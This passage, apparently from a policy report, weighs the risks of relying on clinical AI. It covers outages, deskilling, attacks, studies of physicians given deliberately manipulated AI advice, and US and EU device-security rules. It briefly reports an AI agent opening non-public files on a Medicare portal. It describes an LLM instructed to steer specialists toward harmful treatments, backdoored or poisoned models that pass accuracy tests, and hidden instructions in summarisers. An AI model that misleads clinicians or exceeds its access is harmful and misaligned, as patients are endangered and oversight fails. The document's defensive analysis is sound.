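After ten days, 2,000 scans are waiting, and the department has no spare capacity to clear them when the software returns. If it had kept 13 radiologists, it would have no backlog, but it would also have saved nothing on staff.

This matters most when the AI fails but the rest of the hospital keeps working, for instance because the AI company has been attacked. If ransomware has also disabled the scanners and the PACS, extra radiologists will have few scans to read.

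Doctors may also get worse at working without the software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics in Poland that had begun using AI to point out growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5).

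The study was observational, so something other than fading skill may explain the fall. Critics pointed out that the clinics were doing many more colonoscopies by the second period, which could have left doctors tired or rushed. The patients examined without AI might also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI, the kind of check Neprash and colleagues used for ransomware. All the doctors were experienced, so the study does not show what happens to trainees who learn with AI from the start, who may be the greater worry.

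If the whole difference came from lost skill, doctors in an outage would miss an adenoma in about six more patients out of every 100 than if they had never used AI. A hospital should weigh that against the extra adenomas doctors find on days when the software works. A short outage could do much less harm than the AI prevents over a year, but a long one after years of dependence might not.

### When many hospitals share one supplier

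The Synnovis attack shows how an attack on one company can disrupt many providers at once. Popular AI products could create the same risk. Suppose ten neighbouring hospitals each use a different AI supplier, and each supplier has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a year. An average of 0.2 hospitals a year would lose their AI. If all ten shared one supplier with the same 2% chance, the average would still be 0.2, but an outage would affect all ten hospitals at once.

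Losing AI tools is worse when several hospitals lose them at the same time, because hospitals rely on each other in a crisis. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients that attacked hospitals could not treat. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. Neighbouring hospitals could help much less if the same attack had disabled their own software.

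Attackers already appear to be targeting suppliers more. Comparitech's count of ransomware attacks on healthcare businesses, including technology and billing companies, rose 36% in the first half of 2026, compared with 3% for care providers. In *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, Geller (2026) lists industry consolidation among the causes of serious hacking risks.

A shared supplier can also fail without an attack. The National reported that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 left hundreds of NHS hospitals and GP surgeries unable to confirm appointments or see patient information. But a large supplier may have better security staff than a small hospital could afford, and if so, sharing one makes outages less likely, even though each affects more hospitals. Hospitals can reduce the damage by running the model on their own servers, as the PACS-AI platform does. The model can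 then keep working if the supplier goes offline, although ransomware inside the hospital could still stop it.

### Attackers with AI

AI can also make attacks cheaper. An attacker has a financial reason to try when

*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the expected payment and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Software that writes convincing emails or finds weaknesses in a network reduces *c* and may increase *p*, so hospitals that were not worth attacking before may become targets.

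Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven says generative AI has made phishing messages more personal and lets attackers write them in the victim's own language. He describes busy clinicians as ideal targets in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026). John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, argues in Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* that criminals and hostile states now use AI to find software flaws and write malware quickly.

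The figures are less clear. The FBI's 2025 report included a section on AI-enabled crime for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to Paubox, which sells email security to healthcare organisations. Those complaints came from all kinds of victims and made up only about 2% of the total, since the FBI receives around 3,000 complaints a day. The true share is hard to know because victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote an email. By Comparitech's count, attacks on US care providers fell by more than 7% in the first half of 2026.

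AI agents may make cyberattacks less dependent on human skill. In 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. Many attacks that do more damage begin with this kind of access.

If AI does make attacks more common, hospitals will face more of them whether or not they use clinical AI. Removing a tool that reads chest X-rays, for example, would not make criminals' phishing emails less convincing. The prospect of more attacks is therefore a stronger argument for improving hospital security than for using less clinical AI.

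### Preparing for an outage

Network segmentation divides a hospital's network into parts and blocks most traffic between them. If a receptionist opens a malicious attachment, the ransomware may reach the office computers but not the scanners. An AI server can have its own segment, with access to the PACS and little else. Segmentation also lets staff disconnect one part of the network instead of all of it, as long as the boundaries are in sensible places.

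Security measures can conflict with patient care. Preuveneers notes that ward computers often stay logged in for a whole shift, because a doctor must never be locked out of a record in an emergency. He argues that controls have to fit how clinicians work, since people bypass the ones that get in their way.

Hospitals also need downtime procedures for working without their usual systems. For clinical AI, these should specify who will read the scans, which scans can wait and how staff will find out that the AI has not checked the scans. If the software normally moves urgent scans to the top of the queue, a radiologist who does not know it has stopped may assume that the first scans in the queue are still the most urgent.

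Many hospitals have not rehearsed enough. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) reports a survey of 284 people who buy security products for European hospitals. Of these, 59% were confident that their hospital could operate safely for 24 hours without its main electronic records, but only 14% thought it could manage 72 hours. Confidence is a poor measure of readiness, and only a quarter said their hospital had run a full simulation in the past year. Recovery can also take much longer than 72 hours. The Synnovis laboratories needed more than two months to return to full capacity.

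A hospital should also keep backups that an intruder cannot alter and practise restoring them. Before using a restored AI tool on patients, it should check the model's signature and run the model on a set of scans with known diagnoses, because the intruder might have changed the restored version.

Keeping enough staff to work normally without AI is the most expensive precaution. In the radiology example, it takes three extra radiologists, which cancels the saving. But a hospital may need to cover only urgent work. If 300 of the 1,000 daily scans are urgent, four radiologists can read them without AI, and the other six can read as many of the rest as they can. Planned scans would still be late, as planned operations were in London.

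Radiologists could maintain their skill with a much smaller loss of output. If every radiologist spent 10% of their reading time without AI, the department would read 2% fewer scans. Patients whose scans were read in those sessions would lose any benefit of the software, but the hospital could avoid this by having the radiologist record a diagnosis first and then running the AI as a check.

A hospital has little financial reason to pay for all this. McGlave and colleagues estimated that an attack costs an average American hospital about 1.5 million dollars in lost revenue, and that roughly 4% of hospitals suffered one over six years. The expected loss, which does not account for the patients who died, is therefore only about 10,000 dollars a year. Attacks are more common now, and the estimate leaves out the cost of investigations and lawsuits, but even a figure several times higher would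 not pay for one extra radiologist.

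## Whether doctors notice when AI advice has been manipulated

The whole department soon finds out when ransomware stops an AI tool, but the hospital usually depends on a doctor to notice when somebody has changed what the tool recommends. The most common reply to the argument against relying on medical AI is that, although attackers may corrupt the output, a clinician checks it before it affects the patient. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes clinicians as the last line of defence against algorithmic mistakes, and notes that many smaller hospitals lack the expertise and staff to test AI systems properly themselves.

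Several research teams have tested this defence by giving clinicians advice that was wrong on purpose.

### An AI instructed to mislead specialists

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries. All had expertise in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for patients with serious brain injuries and illnesses. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions in anonymised cases, with help from a conversational AI.

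Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, without knowing it. The researchers had instructed the model to steer the physician towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. A consensus of experts had determined which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | AI instructed to help | AI instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
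| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51), based on 2,485 decisions. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the misleading AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

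The physicians avoided the harmful option about half the time, although almost none of them realised that the AI's advice had been manipulated. A doctor can reject a recommendation simply because it seems wrong. That protects that patient, but if she thinks the advice was an ordinary mistake, she has no reason to warn anyone, and the attack continues with the next patient.

Hudes points out in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the study used written cases and is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The physicians had no nurses or pharmacists to question their orders, and no patient whose condition might show that a treatment was wrong. An AI also steered the physicians in both experimental conditions. Without any AI, they would probably have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time, so the 47-point difference overstates the harm compared with doctors working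 alone.

The attacker in this experiment also controlled the model's instructions throughout. A dishonest employee of the supplier or an intruder on its server might manage that, but a patient using a chat window probably could not. If an attacker has that much control, *u*, the share of successful attacks that nobody catches, could be around 0.5, before counting colleagues and later tests that might still reveal the error. That is far too high for a hospital to rely on the doctor alone to catch attacks.

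### Wrong advice about X-rays and mammograms

Jabbour and colleagues published an earlier test in *JAMA* in 2023. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants assessed patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. They reviewed symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each clinician assessed two cases alone and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model.

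Clinicians were 73% accurate on their own. Predictions from the unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also received an explanation of each prediction, but biased predictions still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients. Its explanation highlighted body fat as the basis for the decision, but many clinicians missed this clue or did not act on it.

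This was a test of bias, but a poisoned model that misdiagnosed a chosen group of patients could produce much the same advice. The figures also allow a rough estimate of how common bad advice would have to be before clinicians did better without the AI. If *f* is the share of predictions that are biased, the gains and losses balance when

2.9 × (1 − *f*) = 11.3 × *f*

which gives an *f* of about 20%. With explanations, it is about 33%. An attacker who corrupted one prediction in a thousand would therefore not come close to cancelling the average benefit. But accuracy counts every error equally, and an attacker can choose the errors that do the most harm.

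The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

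| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These images were genuine, unlike the altered mammograms that Zhou and colleagues showed to radiologists, so the evidence against the suggestion was visible in them.

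The experiment was artificial in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. Mistakes could not hurt anyone, so the radiologists may have been less careful than at work. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave them many chances to become suspicious. They would have far fewer with a backdoored model that gave good advice for a year and then failed on one patient.

### Wrong advice for doctors trained to use AI

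Training doctors to question AI may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

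The trial had 44 participants, and about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those whose recommendations contained errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The effect was probably larger than the average among physicians who read the bad advice, because the average includes those who didn't. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that the training did not remove the problem, but not whether it helped.

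Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. The two sets were almost impossible to tell apart, which the paper calls compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. But nobody had manipulated this chatbot, and doctors who followed sound advice could write much the same notes as doctors who reached the same conclusions themselves. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how doctors would respond to manipulated advice.

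### Why doctors accept bad advice

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, comes from more than laziness, since accepting an AI's advice is usually sensible if the AI is usually right. The habit that lets a doctor benefit from the software also makes her vulnerable to an attack. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice led to worse decisions than they made without AI.

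Checking also takes time, and a doctor who repeats all of the AI's work saves none. A hospital that bought the software to see more patients therefore has an incentive to discourage thorough checks. The Pakistani trial allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. It had no group without a time limit, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from time pressure.

When a doctor sees the AI's answer also matters. Once she has read that a scan shows pneumonia, she may look for signs of pneumonia and stop when she finds something that fits. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that seeing the AI's answer first increased deference to it. Some products make this hard to avoid because they offer suggestions while doctors are still gathering information and forming hypotheses. *Real-Time Artificial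 Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested software of this kind and found signs of overreliance.

Doctors also often have nothing independent to check the advice against. A doctor can look up a drug dose in a few seconds, but not whether a particular patient with a brain injury needs surgery tonight. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A conversational AI may make this worse, because it can give a plausible reason for each piece of bad advice.

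This might help explain why the studies disagree about whether experience helps. In the research Columbia DBMI describes, experienced primary care doctors resisted incorrect advice better than medical students did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence. All of Barrit and colleagues' participants already had expertise in the field, so extra years may have made little difference. Their AI also pursued a harmful goal through a whole conversation, instead of giving a single wrong answer.

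The law may also give uncertain doctors a reason to go along with the software. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Yet doctors are also responsible for deciding when to override it, which Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins calls "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

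### Why the check has to be independent

Human review works well only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's. This would apply, for example, if an attacker made an AI misdiagnose 100 patients.

| How the reviewer works | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her own diagnosis, then compares it with the AI's | 80 | 20 |
| Sees the AI's diagnosis first | 40 | 60 |

If the hospital had no AI, the same reviewer would presumably misdiagnose about 20 of these patients. The attack therefore adds no errors when she works independently, but it adds 40 when she sees the advice first. Less reliance on AI would have prevented those 40 errors.

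A second reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem. With two independent reviewers, the number of errors that pass is

100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4

If two reviewers both see the AI's diagnosis and each misses 60 of 100 manipulated ones, about 36 would get past both (100 × 0.6 × 0.6), assuming their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. If the same persuasive answers mislead both reviewers, as many as 60 could get through, and the second reviewer would add cost without catching any more errors.

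As the forged CT scans showed, independence from the AI's advice is no help if the attacker has altered the scan itself.

### Making review more reliable

The simplest remedy is for doctors to record their own view before they see the AI's. If a doctor later changes her mind, the record contains both answers, so a colleague can review the cases in which the AI changed the decision. None of the experiments described here that used deliberately wrong advice tested this, so it is unclear how often doctors would keep their first opinion after a long conversation with an AI that argued against it.

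The main drawback of this remedy is the time it takes. In the earlier staffing example, a radiologist who had to finish her own reading first would read at most 80 scans a day instead of 100, so the hospital would keep any gain in accuracy but lose the saving. For some uses, the remedy defeats the purpose. A doctor who has to read forty pages of notes to form her own view hardly needs a summary of them. The remedy makes most sense for decisions where an error would be severe, such as whether to operate or stop treatment.

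A second source can save some of that time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

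This is a useful gain from a warning that a doctor can read at a glance, but its size is uncertain, and it is unclear from the trial whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced it. The researchers had put the errors into one model's recommendations, so the other three could still give different advice. A false blood result in the patient's record could cause errors in all four. An intruder who controlled the display could also turn the light green. A repeat blood test or a call to the patient's GP is therefore often a better second source than another model, but it takes longer.

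Hospitals could also use software to detect sudden changes in the AI's output. Suppose an AI reads 2,000 scans a month and usually labels 1,600 of them normal. Chance would typically move that number by about 18, so an attack that hid disease in 100 patients would stand out, but not one that hid it in ten. Unlike monitoring missed diagnoses, this doesn't require waiting to learn what was wrong with each patient. It takes none of the doctors' time until there is an alarm, but a new scanner or a bad flu season could also set one off, and somebody would have to investigate.

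Doctors' own doubts may be a better signal if the hospital collects them. In Barrit and colleagues' study, 49 of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading AI did report something unusual about it, or about 26%. If ten doctors used a compromised system and each had an independent 26% chance of reporting something odd, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 95%

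Busy doctors would probably report problems less often than participants in an experiment. They also complain about AI that nobody has attacked, so the hospital would need to know the usual rate of complaints. Pooling reports works best against an attack that affects many patients. If the attacker targets a single patient, only one doctor may have a chance to notice.

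## Security rules for AI medical devices in the United States and the European Union

Doctors miss too much manipulated advice to be the main defence against it, so the companies that make clinical AI must block more attacks themselves. Laws in the United States and the European Union reflect this by letting hospitals use AI as long as its maker builds in security and can show regulators evidence of it. This approach counts against the third premise of the argument against reliance, that nothing reliably stops the harm.

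### Section 524B and the software bill of materials

In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It took effect in March 2023, and from October the FDA was due to include it in the checklist it uses to turn away incomplete applications (Won and Shapiro, *It's the Law Now*, 2023). The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, covers "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the internet connection requirement broadly. Under its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a USB port that technicians use only for servicing is enough.

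A company that applies to sell a cyber device has four duties.

1. It must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the device is on sale. The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a procedure through which outside researchers can report a flaw privately so that the company can fix it before the public learns of it.
2. It must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must also release patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary weaknesses and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.
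3. It must give the FDA a software bill of materials.
4. It must meet any further requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the software components in a product, including those the company bought or downloaded for free. A program that reads scans might contain hundreds of components, including a library for opening DICOM files. If somebody discovers a flaw in that library, a hospital with SBOMs for all its devices can find the affected devices in minutes instead of having to ask every supplier. In addition to the list, the FDA wants to know whether anyone still maintains each component, when support will end and which known weaknesses it has. It recommends that hospitals receive the list in a form computers can read.

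The law requires an SBOM to list a device's software components, but not the data used to train its AI model. A pneumonia detector trained on poisoned X-rays could therefore have a complete SBOM in which no component has a known weakness.

### What the FDA expects companies to show

Section 524B does not set a standard for how much security is enough. The FDA's guidance gives more detail, but it is not binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

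The FDA's guidance starts with a threat model. It recommends that companies treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker there can alter, block or replay data. Mirsky and colleagues had that kind of access when they connected a small computer to a hospital's scanner network. The FDA also recommends that companies consider attacks on their suppliers and update servers, and explain how they would prevent one attack from harming many patients at once.

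The FDA asks companies to assess how easily somebody could exploit each weakness, rather than how often attacks will happen, which it considers impossible to calculate from past data or models. Companies therefore don't need to estimate *a*, the number of serious attempts in a year, for which nobody has a good figure. They also cannot excuse a weakness by pointing out that no one has attacked a similar product. However, this approach makes it hard to tell whether an expensive precaution is worth the money.

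Companies then have to test their defences. The recommended tests include feeding the device malformed data, scanning it for known weaknesses and hiring or assigning people to try to break in. The report on these break-in attempts should describe how independent the testers were from the developers. After the device goes on sale, companies should repeat security tests regularly, for example once a year. They should also record what share of the weaknesses they have fixed, how long the fixes took and how long the fixes took to reach devices in use.

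Most of this is ordinary computer security. That is sensible, since an intruder can use a stolen password without knowing anything about machine learning. But the FDA's list of recommended tests does not mention adversarial examples or poisoned training data, although the agency says its security goals generally apply to devices containing AI.

### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with these attacks more directly. According to Mitra and colleagues, it lists data poisoning, model evasion (which includes adversarial examples), model theft and model inversion among the threats to AI devices. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out details of its training data. The National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the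 FDA document supplements the general cybersecurity guidance.

Model theft is a problem for hospitals as well as the company, because an attacker with a stolen copy can calculate changes to images, as in a white-box attack, and then use them on the hospital's version.

Some of the draft's other recommendations would also help with security, though that is not their main purpose. The FDA asks where training data came from and how the company stored it and tracked its versions. It wants test data that the developers could not see, generally from different hospitals. Where the risk justifies it, the FDA also wants companies to test whether the model can cope with "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". For software that advises doctors, it places weight on studies of how well doctors perform with and without the software. These studies would be more informative about attacks if some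 of the advice were deliberately wrong, as in the experiments on automation bias.

The FDA's guidance was still a draft in mid-July 2026, a year and a half after publication, and its first page is marked not for implementation. In April, Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, said the agency was considering comments before issuing a final version, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA had put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority documents, which MedTech Dive says the agency could finish in 2026 if it had the resources. Companies therefore do not have to follow the most specific American advice on attacks against medical AI.

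### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

European law makes some of the same points binding, but not yet. Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Companies must protect them against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control

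- data poisoning, or attempts to manipulate the training data
- model poisoning, or attempts to manipulate ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- confidentiality attacks, such as those that extract private training data
- exploitation of flaws in the model

This list matches the experiments on medical AI more closely than anything in section 524B does. Another provision, Article 14, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Trained doctors did poorly when given deliberately wrong advice, so awareness alone is unlikely to be enough.

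The AI Act builds on the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which already applies. Under the MDR, companies must develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and tell hospitals what IT protection the software needs. Most diagnostic software also has to pass an inspection by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a device that needs this inspection, or a safety component of one. The notified body is then supposed to check the MDR and AI Act requirements in one procedure.

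Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have begun in August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 August 2028, so device makers have until then to comply with Article 15.

A separate proposal could stop Article 15 from applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would also move medical devices to a section of an AI Act annex where the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product's own law. Devices could then have similar duties, weaker ones, or none for a long time. The revision needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states, and without it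 the August 2028 date stands.

### A brain-bleed detector under both sets of rules

Suppose a company makes software that checks CT scans of the head and alerts a specialist when it finds bleeding. Both the United States and the EU would regulate it as a medical device, because it analyses images and a missed bleed can kill. In the United States, the company would normally have to show that the software is as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale. In the EU, it would need a notified body's approval, and the AI Act would class the software as high-risk.

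| Event | What the FDA recommends | What Article 15 will require |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a scan | Checks that incoming data is authentic and unmodified | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate |
| Someone poisons an update | Signed updates, and controls on suppliers | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate |
| The service stops | A design that copes with lost connections and keeps critical functions safe | Resilience to faults, for example through backups |

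To address the threat of an altered scan, the company could show that its software accepts images only over an authenticated connection to the image archive (PACS) and checks any digital signatures on them. Neither measure would detect a change made to an unsigned scan inside the archive. The FDA notes that cryptographic checks verify that data is intact, not that it is valid.

To show that its model resists invisible noise, a company would have to attack the model and report the results. Neither US nor EU regulators set a minimum score for such tests. Adversarial training protected Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' kidney cancer model from one attack but not from stronger ones, so a company that tried only the weaker attack could truthfully report a good result.

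The rules work well against one kind of poisoned update, in which an intruder puts a false update on the server. The software should reject it because it lacks a valid signature. The FDA recommends this check, along with measures to stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version with known weaknesses.

Security rules work less well if a company unknowingly trains a new version of its model on poisoned scans and digitally signs it. In the United States, the company can get a predetermined change control plan approved in advance, which allows specified updates without a new application each time. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, says the company must follow the plan exactly, and that an update needs a new application if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's acceptance criteria. But a backdoored model could still pass an accuracy test on ordinary scans.

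The FDA also gives a change to an algorithm, with no change to the software's structure or connections, as an example of one unlikely to affect cybersecurity. It recommends less security documentation for such changes. This makes sense for a formula that a programmer has edited and colleagues have reviewed, but less sense for a retrained neural network, because new training data could add a backdoor without changing a line of code. The FDA should exclude retraining from the example, or at least require the company to show where the new data came from.

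The company should explain what happens in an outage, whether the hospital loses its connection or somebody floods the server with requests. The most dangerous design would show an empty list of alerts, which a specialist could mistake for a night with no brain bleeds. A safer one would warn that the software had stopped and show which scans it had not checked. The company can build that warning, but the hospital still has to find somebody to read those scans.

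### What the rules leave out

A lot of clinical AI is not legally a medical device. American law excludes some software that supports a professional's decision, as long as the professional can independently review the reasons for its recommendation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says developers can struggle to tell whether their software counts as a device.

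In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software is excluded from regulation as a medical device. The 2022 guidance had allowed the exclusion only for software that gave a list of options. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, call the new treatment of single recommendations the most consequential change. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA may also choose not to enforce device rules against some documentation tools that include a diagnostic recommendation, provided that a healthcare provider is involved and the tool does not analyse the image itself.

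Relaxing the rules here creates a security risk. A tool that summarises referral letters may never look at a scan, but a hidden instruction can make it leave out a symptom. The exclusion also depends on a doctor reviewing the recommendation properly, and the experiments with manipulated advice give good reason to doubt that this will happen.

General chatbots are mostly outside device law too, because their makers do not sell them for diagnosis or treatment, though a doctor can still ask one about a drug dose. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack and protect them from theft, but these duties concern large-scale risks rather than the accuracy of medical advice. In the United States, Utah could exempt Doctronic's prescription renewals from its own licensing rules, but not from federal device law.

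The rules also leave a gap for older devices. Section 524B applies when a company submits an application, so a scanner authorised in 2018 can remain in use without an SBOM until its maker needs approval for a change. The FDA can still use its general safety powers over older devices, but it would have to do so case by case. Similarly, the AI Act will apply to a system already on sale only if its design later changes significantly.

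New AI often depends on old equipment. Mitra and colleagues describe software for detecting diabetic eye disease, a version of which the FDA authorised in 2022. Its retinal camera comes with a computer running Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2020. They also cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical weaknesses. Replacing expensive scanners is often unrealistic, so the Los Angeles Times' *The Life-or-Death Stakes of Medical Device Cybersecurity* describes network segmentation as a primary defence.

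Device law mostly regulates manufacturers, but hospitals have some duties under other laws. American privacy rules require them to have contingency plans for electronic patient data, and the EU's NIS2 directive requires larger healthcare providers to manage cyber risks and prepare for disruption. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require hospitals to follow the instructions for high-risk AI, monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it. Keeping enough radiologists to work without AI is the hospital's job, but none of these laws requires it.

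### Are the rules too weak or too slow?

Mitra and colleagues provide the best evidence that the rules are too weak. Most of the public summaries they inspected described no adequate security assessment, though companies may have given the FDA fuller ones in confidence. Many of the devices date from before section 524B, and no summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014. Recent summaries mention security more often, so the law may be helping. But Mitra and colleagues argue that the usual methods overlook how an attacker could reach a model through the equipment connected to it, and more paperwork of the same kind would not fix that.

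The lack of a robustness threshold is a weakness in these rules. Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" let regulators adapt to new attacks, but they also let two companies make the same claim after very different tests. Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks the European Commission to encourage benchmarks, and the need for technical standards was one of the reasons for postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A single pass mark for all medical AI would be a mistake, because an attack that is plausible against insurance software may be very unlikely against a brain-bleed detector. Regulators could start by requiring companies to publish which attacks they tried, how strong the attacks were and how often they succeeded.

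The case that the rules are too slow starts from the patients who go without a useful tool while its maker prepares the evidence. If the brain-bleed detector would save 12 people a year from death or serious disability, a six-month delay costs six of them. Suppose hospitals then use it for six years. The extra security is worth the delay only if

harm prevented per year × 6 > 12 × 0.5

which means preventing more than one death or serious disability a year. Nobody knows whether attackers would do that much harm, and for many products they probably would not. The calculation also leaves out small companies that give up because they cannot afford the work. In the EU, device makers have the further complaint that the AI Act makes them prove similar things twice.

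Regulators have tried to limit the delay these rules cause. The FDA expects much less documentation for a thermometer with no connections than for a networked device, and a company with an approved change plan can avoid repeated applications. Encryption, signed updates, software bills of materials (SBOMs) and patching are standard practice across the software industry, so a company that plans for them from the start should not need an extra six months. These protections also don't make the model less accurate. Proving resistance to adversarial examples is more likely to cause a significant delay, and adversarial training can reduce accuracy on genuine scans. For a detector that attackers have little reason to target, a regulator could reasonably require the ordinary protections before approval and let the company continue robustness tests while hospitals use the product.

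## AI in breast screening: what doing without it would cost

The figure of 12 people a year saved by the brain-bleed detector was invented. For most clinical AI, the available estimates are not much better, so *B*, the benefit patients would lose if medicine used AI less, is largely guesswork. Breast screening is an exception, because a large randomised trial in Sweden compared screening with and without AI.

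### How the MASAI trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran at four sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software in the image archive randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after their mammograms. As is normal in the region, two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group, and the second could see the first one's opinion.

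In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's 2023 safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologist saw only after looking at the unmarked images. The program never cleared a mammogram by itself. The 0.8% of examinations it failed to score went to standard reading.

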